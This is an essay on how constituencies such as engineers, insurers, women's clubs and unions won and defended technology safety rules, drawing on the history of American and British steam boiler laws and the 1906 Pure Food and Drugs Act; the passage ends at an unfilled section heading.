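# Who has pushed for technology safety rules, and whether AI weakens them

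## What a constituency contributes to a safety rule

A technology safety rule legally requires the people who make, sell or run something dangerous to limit the harm it does to others. American governments have written such rules for steam boilers, food and drugs, mines and cars, and legislators are now writing them for artificial intelligence. A rule often follows shortly after a disaster, but usually somebody also had to ask for it. Engineers' societies, women's clubs, unions, insurers and trial lawyers have all pressed for safety rules, and some of them continued to defend the rules afterwards.

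Such a group is a constituency: people or firms with a shared stake in a rule and enough organization to press for it or defend it. A shared stake alone is not enough, which is why everyone's interest in clean air does not make everyone a constituency. AI needs safety rules, but it may also change how much employers depend on their workers and how cheaply a small group can do the research and lobbying of a large one. Judging how these changes would affect safety rules requires some idea of what constituencies do for a rule and whether rules need them at all.

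### Why safety rules are hard to win

A safety rule may well fail even if it would leave the country better off. For example, a hypothetical rule might prevent injuries worth $5 a year to each of 10 million people and cost four firms $8 million a year each. The public would gain $50 million a year and the firms would lose $32 million, a net gain of $18 million a year for the country.

One of the 10 million might wonder whether to spend an evening writing to a legislator. If the letter raised the chance of passage by one in a million, which is a generous estimate, it would be worth $50 a year to the public as a whole and 0.0005 cents a year to the writer. And if the rule passes, the writer gets the $5 whether or not they wrote. Someone who counts only their own gain will therefore leave the writing to others, who can reason the same way. This is the free-rider problem, which the economist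 Mancur Olson made central to the study of politics. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that a large group with a common interest does not automatically act on it. Its members need some individual incentive to join, or somebody has to compel them.

The firms have an easier time. A firm that can cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves an expected $800,000 a year, which can pay for a lot of lobbying. Firms can also free-ride on each other, but with only four of them, it is hard to do so unnoticed. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner 1974) borrows an argument from the economics of cartels that when only a few stand to gain, each knows the others will probably stop contributing if it does, so all tend to keep contributing.

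Olson's point about incentives explains much about who has pushed for safety rules. Unions, professional societies and insurers already have members or customers who pay for something else (a wage contract, a credential, an insurance policy), so they can spend some of that money on politics without having to recruit anyone to the cause.

Still, the free-rider problem is only a tendency. Posner noted that farmers and the members of many occupations are very numerous and have nonetheless won favorable regulation. Large groups have more votes, and they need less money from each member, since 10,000 members giving $1 each raise as much as ten giving $1,000 each. A $2 million campaign for the invented rule would need only 20 cents from each beneficiary, but someone would still have to collect it.

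In *The Politics of Regulation*, a book he edited in 1980, the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this kind of reasoning to sort policies into four types, based on whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or are spread across many. *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book (DeLong 1982), sets out the types. The examples in brackets come from a Stanford handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

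| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (river and harbor works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The invented rule belongs at the top right, with most safety rules. The politics there is called "entrepreneurial" because somebody has to act for beneficiaries who are not acting for themselves. DeLong repeats a good objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck that often no one knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This is frequently true of new technologies.

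A rule can also move from one box to another. Suppose half of the $50 million benefit from avoided injuries would go to 5,000 workers in the four firms' own plants. The rule is then worth $5,000 a year to each of them, which gives them a strong reason to organize. Much of what a constituency does for a safety rule starts with a group like this one, whose members each have a large stake in a benefit that looks diffuse.

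### Resources and leverage

A group's resources are the members, money, expertise, staff time and public attention it can use in politics. Its leverage, which people often write about as if it were the same thing, is its ability to harm a company or politician who refuses its demands, for example by striking, suing, voting against them or withholding a permit.

The sociologist Frances Fox Piven observes in *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (2008) that scholars of power tend to list assets such as money, prestige and technical skill. People who are already powerful hold most of those assets, so the lists cannot explain why anyone else ever wins. Piven's explanation is "interdependent power". Anyone who contributes to a cooperative arrangement, whether by mining coal or cleaning toilets, has potential power over the others in it because they can stop contributing.

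Spare time illustrates the difference between having a political resource and having leverage. The political scientist Robert Dahl began a list of political resources with control over one's time, and Piven remarks that the unemployed should in that case be very influential. Unemployed workers in Argentina did win unemployment subsidies from the government, but though their time was a resource, their leverage came from blocking roads. Conversely, a learned society may have a large endowment and the best experts in the country, and a minister may still be able to ignore its reports without consequence.

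Luders (2012), in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on the American civil rights movement, argues that the balance between the cost of disruption and the cost of giving in largely predicts how a movement's target responds. For each of the four firms above, giving in costs $8 million a year. A petition costs a firm almost nothing, but a strike that costs it $1 million a day would exceed a year's compliance costs after eight days.

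Most leverage goes unused. To use it, according to Piven, people have to notice that others depend on them, act together, often break rules that exist to stop them, and get by while the cooperation they also depend on is interrupted. Getting by takes savings, so a group with leverage but no resources may not be able to use it for long.

### The jobs a group can do

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes three streams that feed into a new policy: recognition of a problem, development of workable proposals, and a political environment of elections, advocacy and public mood. A constituency can contribute to any of the three, and it has two more roles once the rule exists.

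**Putting the danger on the agenda.** Disasters often bring dangers to officials' attention. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that does this, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland defines it as an event that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a warning of harm, that concerns a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of almost simultaneously. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

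Many disasters, however, lead to no new rules. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which draw wide attention but seldom produce laws. The chance to act is short, lasting roughly as long as the press and public are watching the disaster and the recovery, and organized groups compete over what happens in that time. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event. A group that has already drafted a rule has an advantage. Slow harms may never create this kind of opportunity. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 did not meet the definition of a focusing event, since it unfolded gradually and experts had expected something like it. When harm builds up slowly, someone has to keep counting the cases and publishing the totals.

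**Supplying expertise.** A rule has to be one that engineers can follow and inspectors can check, and legislators rarely know how to write one. Experts can also keep their influence after the rule is drafted, because agencies hire from the professions. DeLong notes that Wilson's book returns repeatedly to how much the norms of lawyers, economists and engineers determine what an agency does.

A constituency can carry a bill by finding a sponsor, counting votes, fighting off bad amendments and coming back the next year. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a good example in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), an interview with him and his co-author Taeku Lee. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, set out to put a privacy law on the state ballot. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy misused Facebook users' data,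 the measure looked certain to win. Legislators passed their own privacy law in 2018 because they would be free to amend it later, and companies immediately began to undermine it. Mactaggart returned in 2020 with a second measure, which legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56% of voters backed it.

A constituency can help check that a rule is enforced. Posner suggested that legislatures do this badly because they create an agency when interest in a problem is high, then lack the time to keep checking on it once other problems fill the calendar. Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, in *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, studied how federal antipoverty money reached the US South between 1965 and 1968. They argue that pressure from social movements was pivotal to enforcement, and that disrupting the businesses opposed to a policy was an effective way to apply that pressure.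 Agencies also need supporters. DeLong reports that OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, got into more trouble over a booklet warning farmers about slippery manure than over any of its more important actions.

**Resisting repeal.** Culpepper expects corporate interests to gradually weaken most rules passed after a scandal. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. In 2018 the first Trump administration exempted more banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from some of its requirements, and Silicon Valley Bank ran into a crisis in 2023. Piven's account of the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to form unions, is more hopeful. Mass strikes forced the concession, but a different kind of leverage, labor's influence in elections, helped protect at least some of the gains in the decades that followed.

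### Rival explanations

Perhaps groups of this kind take the credit for rules that would have passed without them. There are three serious versions of this suspicion.

According to the public interest theory, governments regulate because the public wants something harmful or unfair corrected. That is sometimes true, but Posner objects that nobody has explained how a public perception becomes a statute, whereas economists can explain how self-interested trades add up to an efficient market. If the theory were right, one would expect rules to follow the size of the harm, regardless of who was organized.

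Capture theory holds that the regulated industry gets the rules it wants. Railroads supported the first Interstate Commerce Act because it restricted price discrimination, which was breaking up their cartels. The economist George Stigler broadened the idea, treating regulation as a product that goes to the groups that value it and can organize to get it. Signs that a safety rule fits this theory would be large firms testifying for the bill and compliance costs falling mainly on their smaller or newer rivals.

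Posner thought Stigler's version was the most promising theory available, but conceded that it could be made to fit almost any observation. Although American carmakers were few, rich and easy to organize, they failed to stop safety and emission controls, and even this did not count as a refutation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test theories of this kind against what the agencies did. He concluded that capture theory was much too simple, and declined to replace it with another general theory. DeLong quotes him as saying that a single explanation of regulation is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease."

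The last rival explanation is that ambitious officials and journalists deserve the credit. Culpepper and Lee have the best evidence for it. During the fight over Dodd-Frank, Senator Carl Levin's staff went through about two million Goldman Sachs emails and found bankers disparaging an investment that the bank was selling to its own clients. Levin read the emails out at a televised hearing, and Republican resistance to the bill collapsed within days. Their account mentions no mass membership organization. Culpepper and Lee also ran survey experiments in six countries, and people who read real news coverage of a corporate scandal were more favorable to regulating companies than people who did not. Emphasizing the victims added little, which surprised Lee. But these experiments measure opinion, which doesn't always lead to law, and Lee acknowledges that the average effect across all scandals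 might be small.

Several of these explanations can hold for the same rule. A senator may support it for publicity, a large firm to burden its competitors, and a union to prevent deaths among its members.

### How to tell whether a group mattered

Timing is the easiest evidence to gather. A group's claim to have influenced a rule is stronger if the group asked for the rule before the disaster, or if the statute follows the group's draft. But a disaster can increase a group's membership and prompt a law in the same month, so timing alone is weak evidence. Votes are somewhat better. If legislators from heavily unionized districts support a bill more often than party colleagues from elsewhere, the union may have moved them, but they may also be responding to more dangerous workplaces in those districts.

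The most persuasive method is to compare many places or workplaces with and without the group, while allowing for other differences between them. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, did this for the sit-ins of early 1960, in which black students occupied seats at segregated lunch counters in the American South. They studied 334 cities and adjusted for factors that make protest more likely, such as local civil rights organizations, black incomes and the strength of the segregationist vote. A sit-in multiplied the odds that a city's lunch counters would desegregate by the end of the year by about five, which would raise a one in ten chance to better than one in three. The effect was still more than fourfold when they compared only cities within the same state, but leaving out one of the control variables cut it to 2.8 and left it just short of statistical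 significance.

Membership in the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization, had a separate effect. Going from 22 members to 354 almost quadrupled the odds of desegregation, yet membership did not predict where the sit-ins took place. So resources and leverage each seem to have contributed to desegregation, and they did not always come from the same people.

Two cautions carry over to safety rules. First, sit-ins also raised the odds in nearby cities that had none, perhaps because shopkeepers there gave way before the students arrived. Comparing places with and without a group can therefore understate what the group did. Second, the lunch counters were unusually good targets. They were visible and already depended on black customers, and the businesses could usually concede without a legislative vote. Biggs and Andrews expect disruption to achieve less where the target does not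 depend on the people protesting. Most earlier studies, which added up protest across whole states or countries and looked for an effect on policy, had found no direct effect.

### Durability

Durability is how long a rule stays in force with officials actually enforcing it, not just how long it stays on paper. A rule can end in four ways. The legislature can repeal it. A federal law or order can preempt it, which means blocking states or localities from making or enforcing their own rules. Officials can delay it by postponing the date it takes effect. Or the government can leave the text alone but weaken enforcement by cutting inspectors or funding, or by losing the will to bring cases. Research on how often legislatures repeal laws covers only the first of these.

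Some of these routes are more visible than others. Repeal usually takes a public vote, which gives the rule's defenders a date and something to rally against. Weakening enforcement may only require leaving a few posts unfilled, which only someone still watching years later will notice. By then, most of the 10 million people with $5 at stake will have stopped watching, but the four firms will still have a reason to watch because each will still be paying $8 million a year.

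## Steam boilers: engineers, insurers and inspectors

The first U.S. federal safety rules for a technology covered steamboat boilers. A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure, and it can explode if the metal gives way. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 boats blew up on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Passengers had little in common beyond having bought a ticket, which made it hard for them to organize. Most of the people who took up the problem were engineers and scientists.

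### The Franklin Institute and the Act of 1838

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, but steamboat owners refused to help the men he sent. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, had set up its own committee on explosions. The committee had excellent scientists but no money for experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments, which the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache estimated would cost about $1,500. Historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

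The committee built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and it blew up test boilers in a quarry. It burst one boiler by raising the pressure slowly, although many rivermen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could do this. It also found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further, which contradicted one reputable engineer's claim that the water flashed into explosive steam. Its reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended boiler inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

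Congress was not interested at first. Explosions in 1824 and 1830 led to bills, but they failed. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not act until April, when the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. By then Congress had more to work with than after the earlier explosions, because it had a technical report and a bill that had already passed the Senate.

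*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why the resulting law was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the Act did not tell them what to look for. The boat's owner paid $5 per inspection, and these fees were the inspector's only income from the job, so he had good reason to be lenient. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

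### The Act of 1852

Steamboat engineers, who ran the engines, played a large part in replacing this law. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes several of them. Alfred Guthrie of Chicago spent 16 months and $1,000 of his own money riding steamboats as an ordinary passenger to find out why boilers exploded, then advised the Senate committee that was drafting the bill. Benjamin Crawford, a former president of a steamboat engineers' association, helped write the bill. The Cincinnati engineers' association devised the provisions for examining and licensing engineers. Guthrie and Crawford both became supervising inspectors under the new law.

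Disasters again helped bring about a safety law. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the Act passed. That total looks high, since the rates Langlois and colleagues calculated imply about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

The law the U.S. Congress passed that August was far more specific than the old one. It put an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers in each of 25 districts, with nine supervising inspectors above them. Once a year the boiler inspector had to fill each boiler on a passenger steamer with water and pump up the pressure. A high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its working pressure, so a standard new boiler rated at 110 pounds per square inch had to pass at 165. (Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or cracks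 instead of exploding.) Ironmakers had to stamp their boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Engineers and pilots needed a license, which they had to renew every year and could lose for negligence.

The Act also changed how inspectors were paid. Owners no longer paid the inspector who decided whether their boat could sail. Their fees of $20 to $35 a year for each boat went to the Treasury, as did the $5 that engineers and pilots paid for a first license and the $1 they paid for each renewal. The Treasury paid local inspectors fixed salaries of $200 to $2,000. Langlois and colleagues write that the government, rather than the owners, now paid for inspections, but the text of the Act shows that owners went on paying.

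Owners also got some of what they wanted. Western owners had wanted a new inspection system, and owners and other businessmen pushed for engineers to be licensed, possibly because licensing shifted some of the cost of training and selecting them. Congress also dropped the provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, as owners had urged.

### Did the steamboat laws work?

The historian John Burke gave the older account in 1966. As Langlois and colleagues summarize it, the unregulated system was failing. Public outcry over the deaths (some 3,270 between 1816 and 1848, by one estimate) and the efforts of people with scientific and technical knowledge slowly weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest would keep passengers safe.

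Langlois and colleagues doubted that the system was failing. Death totals are a poor guide when traffic is growing quickly, and passengers and crews on the western rivers traveled a combined 50 million miles or so in 1825 and about 2 billion in 1852. For every 100 million miles people traveled, there were about 8 explosions in 1825, 0.8 in 1852 and 0.2 in 1853. The first figure rests on only four explosions, but the rate fell throughout the period, and the decline began long before any effective law.

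They then estimated the effect of each law, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect, but their coefficients imply that the 1852 Act cut the explosion rate by about 65% and the death rate by about 83%. They also projected the earlier pattern forward, as if Congress had done nothing in 1852. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, much of the law's effect was to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway, which still saved lives in the meantime.

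The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The law reached all the western passenger boats at about the same time, so the estimated effect may include the effects of anything else that changed around 1852. One candidate is the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, and owners had been adopting the pump widely in the years just before the Act. Langlois and colleagues repeated the analysis with false dates for the law, and found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects for 1854 and 1856 than for the real date. This is reassuring, but the data cover only eight years after the law.

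They also suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. The timing does not fit this claim well, although I&T-style stories of the quarry experiments make it appealing.

The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000. By then the explosion rate had been falling for two decades. The study contains no evidence about the other half of Burke's account, which concerns who got the laws passed.

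### The engineers against the safety guard

The 1852 Act also required each high-pressure boiler to carry a piece of alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler got too hot. Many engineers hated this device. The Treasury preferred a version called the Evans safety guard, which a Pittsburgh inventor had developed from the Franklin Institute's research. By 1855 it was on hundreds of steamboats.

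Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and some wired them down so they could not work. Many inspectors sympathized. One engineer swore that Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St. Louis, had told him to "pour the damned thing full of lead." Ross denied it but admitted he thought the guards were useless. In 1859 the Treasury Secretary reminded the inspectors that they had no power to repeal an act of Congress, but the guards still fell out of use in the early 1860s. In 1871 a new law allowed plain tin plugs instead.

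According to Bernhardt, engineers revolted because they resented losing control over their machinery and objected to the cost and the inventor's patent monopoly. They also had a technical case, since the alloy often melted at pressures the boat's certificate allowed. The *Princess* exploded in 1859 with a guard on every boiler, though one captain suspected somebody had tied them down. It is hard to say how well the guards would have worked if engineers had left them alone.

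The engineers supported licensing because it kept out untrained competitors and promised them more authority and better pay. They opposed the guard because it was meant to override them. They won because the guard depended on their cooperation, which is the kind of leverage Piven describes. The Treasury could prosecute an engineer occasionally (one pleaded guilty to tampering and paid a $200 fine), but it could not watch every boiler.

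### On land, insurers came first

The steamboat acts did not apply to boilers in factories and mills or on farms. The boiler manufacturers' trade association, founded in 1889, pushed for inspection laws in various states in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, usually with help from societies of steam engineers, and failed every time. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, says these efforts failed because legislators thought inspection would be a hardship for the makers and buyers of portable boilers, which powered farm machinery and oil wells.

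Edward Meier, a boiler manufacturer, complained that "those needing the inspection most opposed it most violently." He had counted 1,985 reported explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896 and only 157 in cities and towns, although the cities used far more steam power. His count shows why the bills were hard to pass, because the costs would have fallen on many farmers and small businesses, who had votes, and not just on a few large firms. It does not show what inspection would have achieved, since country boilers may also have had less skilled attendants.

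Insurers did part of the job in the meantime. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, regularly inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer that must pay for an explosion has a reason to look for cracked plates beforehand, and it can refuse to cover an owner who will not fix them. (Insurers later took an interest in car safety for much the same reason.) According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford also developed standards for building boilers, which the manufacturers' association adopted in 1889. But none of this bound owners who did not buy a policy.

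Inspection could also miss defects. On March 20, 1905, an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 150. A company witness testified that the boiler had seemed in good condition at an inspection the previous December. Investigators found a crack in one of its riveted seams, and a Hartford manager called the defect impossible to discover. A judge held the company blameless. Thousands of similar boilers were in use, and if inspectors could not find such cracks, the obvious remedy was to control how manufacturers built the seams. The factory also stored naphtha, a flammable solvent, behind the boiler house, and an engineering study estimated that the death toll would have been only a quarter as high without it.

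A second shoe factory boiler exploded in Lynn in December 1906. Only one person died, but ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says the two explosions together moved the governor to demand action in his inaugural address. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference." The first rules filled three pages. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers and guidelines for plugs and rivets. It probably helped that Massachusetts was a factory state, where owners of farm boilers had less influence.

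### How a private code became law

The mechanical engineers' professional society then wrote a code for the whole country. The society could not make law, so the code became binding in stages, and different people paid for each stage.

1. **Volunteers drafted it.** Meier, who had seen the state bills fail in the 1890s, was president of the society by 1911 and proposed the code that year. ASME notes that John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Brennan's list of the other members has an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer, two boiler manufacturers and a mechanical engineer. They or their employers paid for the work in time. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, ran to 114 pages and bound nobody.

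2. **States adopted it.** A technical standard, whether for boilers or for AI, becomes law only when a legislature or agency requires people to follow it. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules does this today by incorporating the society's standards into its own regulations. In California, the Industrial Accident Commission could turn the recommendations of unpaid advisers into binding safety orders. Taxpayers paid for the officials, but got most of the engineering for free.

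3. **Inspectors agreed to accept each other's work.** States had their own rules and stamps, and one witness recalled seeing a boiler with 22 of them. In 1919 Ohio's chief inspector brought his counterparts together to form the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Its aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." Manufacturers registered boilers with the board for a filing fee of 25 cents to $3, depending on size. By 1924 there were 20,000 boilers with its stamp and 338 inspectors with its commission.

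4. **Public and insurance inspectors enforced it.** Many states accept inspections by qualified insurance company employees in place of visits by their own staff. Boiler owners pay for these through their premiums, and for state inspections through fees or taxes.

No stage placed a large burden on any one group, and most of the groups involved gained from the result. Manufacturers could sell one design in many states, for instance, and insurers faced fewer claims. According to capture theory, established manufacturers could also use the code against makers of cheaper boilers, which is plausible given who sat on the committee. Brennan's list includes nobody from the farms that had opposed the earlier bills or from the unions whose members worked beside the boilers.

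### Britain: inspection as a way to avoid regulation

British engineers also organized inspections, partly to keep the government out. In 1855, the famous engineer Sir William Fairbairn founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler. The association's inspectors gave advice that members were free to ignore. Fairbairn said the association would also remove "any pretence for Government inspection" (quoted in Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*).

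The association did not solve the problem of boiler explosions. Only 271 of the 635 steam users Fairbairn invited joined at the start, and recorded deaths from explosions in Britain rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, though the number of boilers also grew. Some owners stayed away because the association offered no insurance, which it believed encouraged carelessness. Competition from insurers forced it to offer a financial guarantee in 1864. Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, but the insurer had so little to lose that it sometimes did not inspect.

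In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for government inspection of boilers. The Manchester association sent the Home Office counter-proposals, directors of an insurance company went to London to lobby, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A parliamentary committee chaired by a member of the association's committee then studied the question and opposed compulsory inspection. No trade union official gave evidence. When unions took up the issue in the mid-1870s, they wanted the government to certify the men who tended boilers. They claimed that employers opposed this because it would raise wages, and that insurers opposed it because they would lose policies.

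The association eventually asked for legislation. Its records at the Science Museum Group include proposals it sent to the Home Secretary in 1876 and 1880. Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act in 1882, but it provided for inquiries after explosions, not for regular inspection.

Engineers and insurers helped block government inspection in Britain and, a generation later, helped build a compulsory system in the United States. They may have responded differently because government inspectors would have competed with the British associations and insurers for their main business, whereas under the American code engineers drafted the rules and insurers kept much of the inspection work.

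## The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906: women's clubs, chemists and rival producers

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was the first broad federal law on the purity and labeling of food and medicine in the United States. It banned interstate trade in products that were falsely labeled or adulterated, meaning cheapened or contaminated with something else. Labels also had to disclose eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. The first broad bill had reached Congress in 1879, and the Library of Congress (2024) counts more than 100 proposals between 1880 and 1906.

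The law stood to benefit everyone who ate, a group even more scattered than steamboat passengers, and watered milk gets less news coverage than a burst boiler. The main campaigners for the law were members of women's clubs, government chemists, doctors, and producers who wanted to hurt a competitor.

### Why the bills kept failing

Many of the early fights were about cheap substitutes. Margarine cost much less than butter and sold well to working-class households. In 1886 dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine at 2 cents a pound and to charge each manufacturer $600 a year, according to the economists Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006).

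The margarine law had to defeat only one industry, but the pure food bills covered nearly all food, drink and medicine, and each provision added opponents. In 1892 corn and hog farmers backed a bill because rivals were stretching lard with cottonseed oil. It passed the Senate, but representatives of the cottonseed producers stopped it in the House. Makers of cream-of-tartar baking powder wanted wording that would hurt the cheaper alum kind, and by 1900 any wording would have offended one side. Distillers of straight whiskey, mostly in Kentucky and nearby states, were losing customers to blended whiskey and wanted labels to disclose what was in it. The blenders objected that this would give away trade secrets.

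Including medicines brought the bill more opponents. The American Medical Association wanted to restrict patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public. Many were dangerous, but they also competed with doctors. The manufacturers' association warned that a broad definition of drugs "would practically destroy" the trade, and newspapers that depended on the trade's advertising also lobbied against it.

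Some large food companies wanted a federal law because state laws conflicted. A Chicago wholesaler told the Senate that he needed a lawyer for each state. State laws were also often weak. Only half of them made an agency responsible for enforcement, and out-of-state sellers could avoid them by shipping goods in an unbroken package. But some state officials opposed a federal law because it might make them redundant.

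Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, tried to negotiate a compromise at three national congresses between 1898 and 1900. About 400 delegates attended the first, according to *For Pure Food*, a June 1898 report. *The Long Struggle for the Law*, a Food and Drug Administration history, says the congresses made progress but could not settle the disputes over margarine, baking powder and whiskey. The House later passed a bill twice, but business lobbies killed it both times, mostly through procedural delay.

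### Club women and chemists

The General Federation of Women's Clubs linked local clubs across the country, and the Women's Christian Temperance Union campaigned against alcohol. Both already had members, meetings and dues, so they avoided much of the free-rider problem. The federation wanted pure food and honest labels. The temperance union was especially interested in patent medicines because so many contained alcohol.

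The federation also recruited the National Consumers League, which began in 1899 by trying to protect women and children in the garment trades. The federation had supported that work, and when it asked for help with pure food in return, the league agreed, according to *Old Methods Not Up to New Ways* (2019). Alice Lakey, who chaired the league's food committee from 1905, lobbied Congress.

These groups had little leverage. In 1906 women could vote for Congress in only four states. They did most of the household shopping, but a boycott works only if shoppers can tell which products to avoid, and the complaint about adulteration was that they could not. They did have numbers, time and a claim to know about food. On February 17, 1906, the Chicago reformer Jane Addams told more than 200 women that choosing and preparing food had been their business for a thousand years, and that a federal law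 was the same work on a larger scale. *Traditional Housekeeping and Pure Food* (1906), a report of the speech in the Jane Addams Digital Edition, shows how closely the women worked with producers. A dairy and pure food trade show had invited the federation and the Consumers League to run the program.

Wiley supplied much of the expertise. His bureau had published studies of adulteration since 1887. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives to volunteers from the department to test the effects on their digestion, and newspapers called them the "Poison Squad". He spoke regularly at women's clubs, which could petition Congress, and his chemists analyzed patent medicines for groups that wanted evidence against them. He also had a stake in the law, since his bureau would enforce it.

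The evidence that food was harming people was weaker than campaigners suggested. Law and Libecap found little sign that manufactured foods were poisoning people on a large scale, and scientists at the hearings disagreed about preservatives such as borax. The evidence of fraud was much stronger. Sellers were watering milk and adding glucose to preserves without telling anyone. Patent medicines were a more serious danger than food because people were taking the alcohol and opiates in them without knowing it.

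### What the Senate votes show

In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams on patent medicines. Adams estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year. Another article, by Mark Sullivan, exposed how patent medicine makers used their advertising to influence newspapers. The American Medical Association's journal reprinted Adams's articles, and doctors and women's groups wrote to Congress. President Theodore Roosevelt asked for a law in December, and the Senate passed one on February 21, 1906.

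Law and Libecap tested whether this kind of exposé, known as muckraking, broke the deadlock. The only earlier recorded vote they could find to compare with 1906 was on March 3, 1903, when senators voted on whether to consider a very similar bill. For each vote, Law and Libecap estimated how a senator's chance of voting yes depended on the strength of various interests in his state, allowing for party and ideology.

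| Interest in the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine production | Less support | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey | Less support | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey | More support | More support |
| Doctors per 1,000 people | No clear effect | More support (weak evidence) |
| Temperance union dues per 1,000 people | No clear effect | More support |
| Large food manufacturers | No clear effect | No clear effect |
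| Food makers using preservatives | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Temperance union dues stand in for the strength of reform groups generally. Law and Libecap's figures imply that in 1906 a senator from a state with dues one standard deviation above the average was about 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes. In 1903 the difference was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that muckraking roused consumers to lobby and made it politically damaging to keep siding with the medicine makers and blenders.

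That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. A change from "no clear effect" to "more support" may not be statistically significant. If the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for temperance dues about one time in eight. The whiskey results depend on only seven states, which may have differed in other ways. The votes also weren't equivalent, since the 1903 vote was on whether to take up a bill on the last full day of that Congress.

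The Senate passed the 1906 bill by 63 votes to 4, but Law and Libecap give the share voting yes as 71%, which is close to 63 out of a full chamber of 90. They apparently counted senators who did not vote as no votes. This is defensible, because opponents of these bills usually preferred delay to open debate, but it means that the 1906 analysis largely measures who was willing to turn up and vote yes.

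The Senate had already passed the food bill when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book at the end of February 1906, though it had run as a serial in a socialist paper in 1905. The novel, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, usually gets much of the credit for the Act, and it probably mattered more in the House. According to the FDA's history, the scandal cut meat sales in half. House leaders still seemed ready to let the bill die, so Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on a vote, while Wiley's coalition made a last push. Roosevelt signed the Act on June 30, the same day as a separate meat inspection law. In 1838, too, the Senate had already passed a boiler bill when a shock moved the House to act.

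### Were consumers only an excuse?

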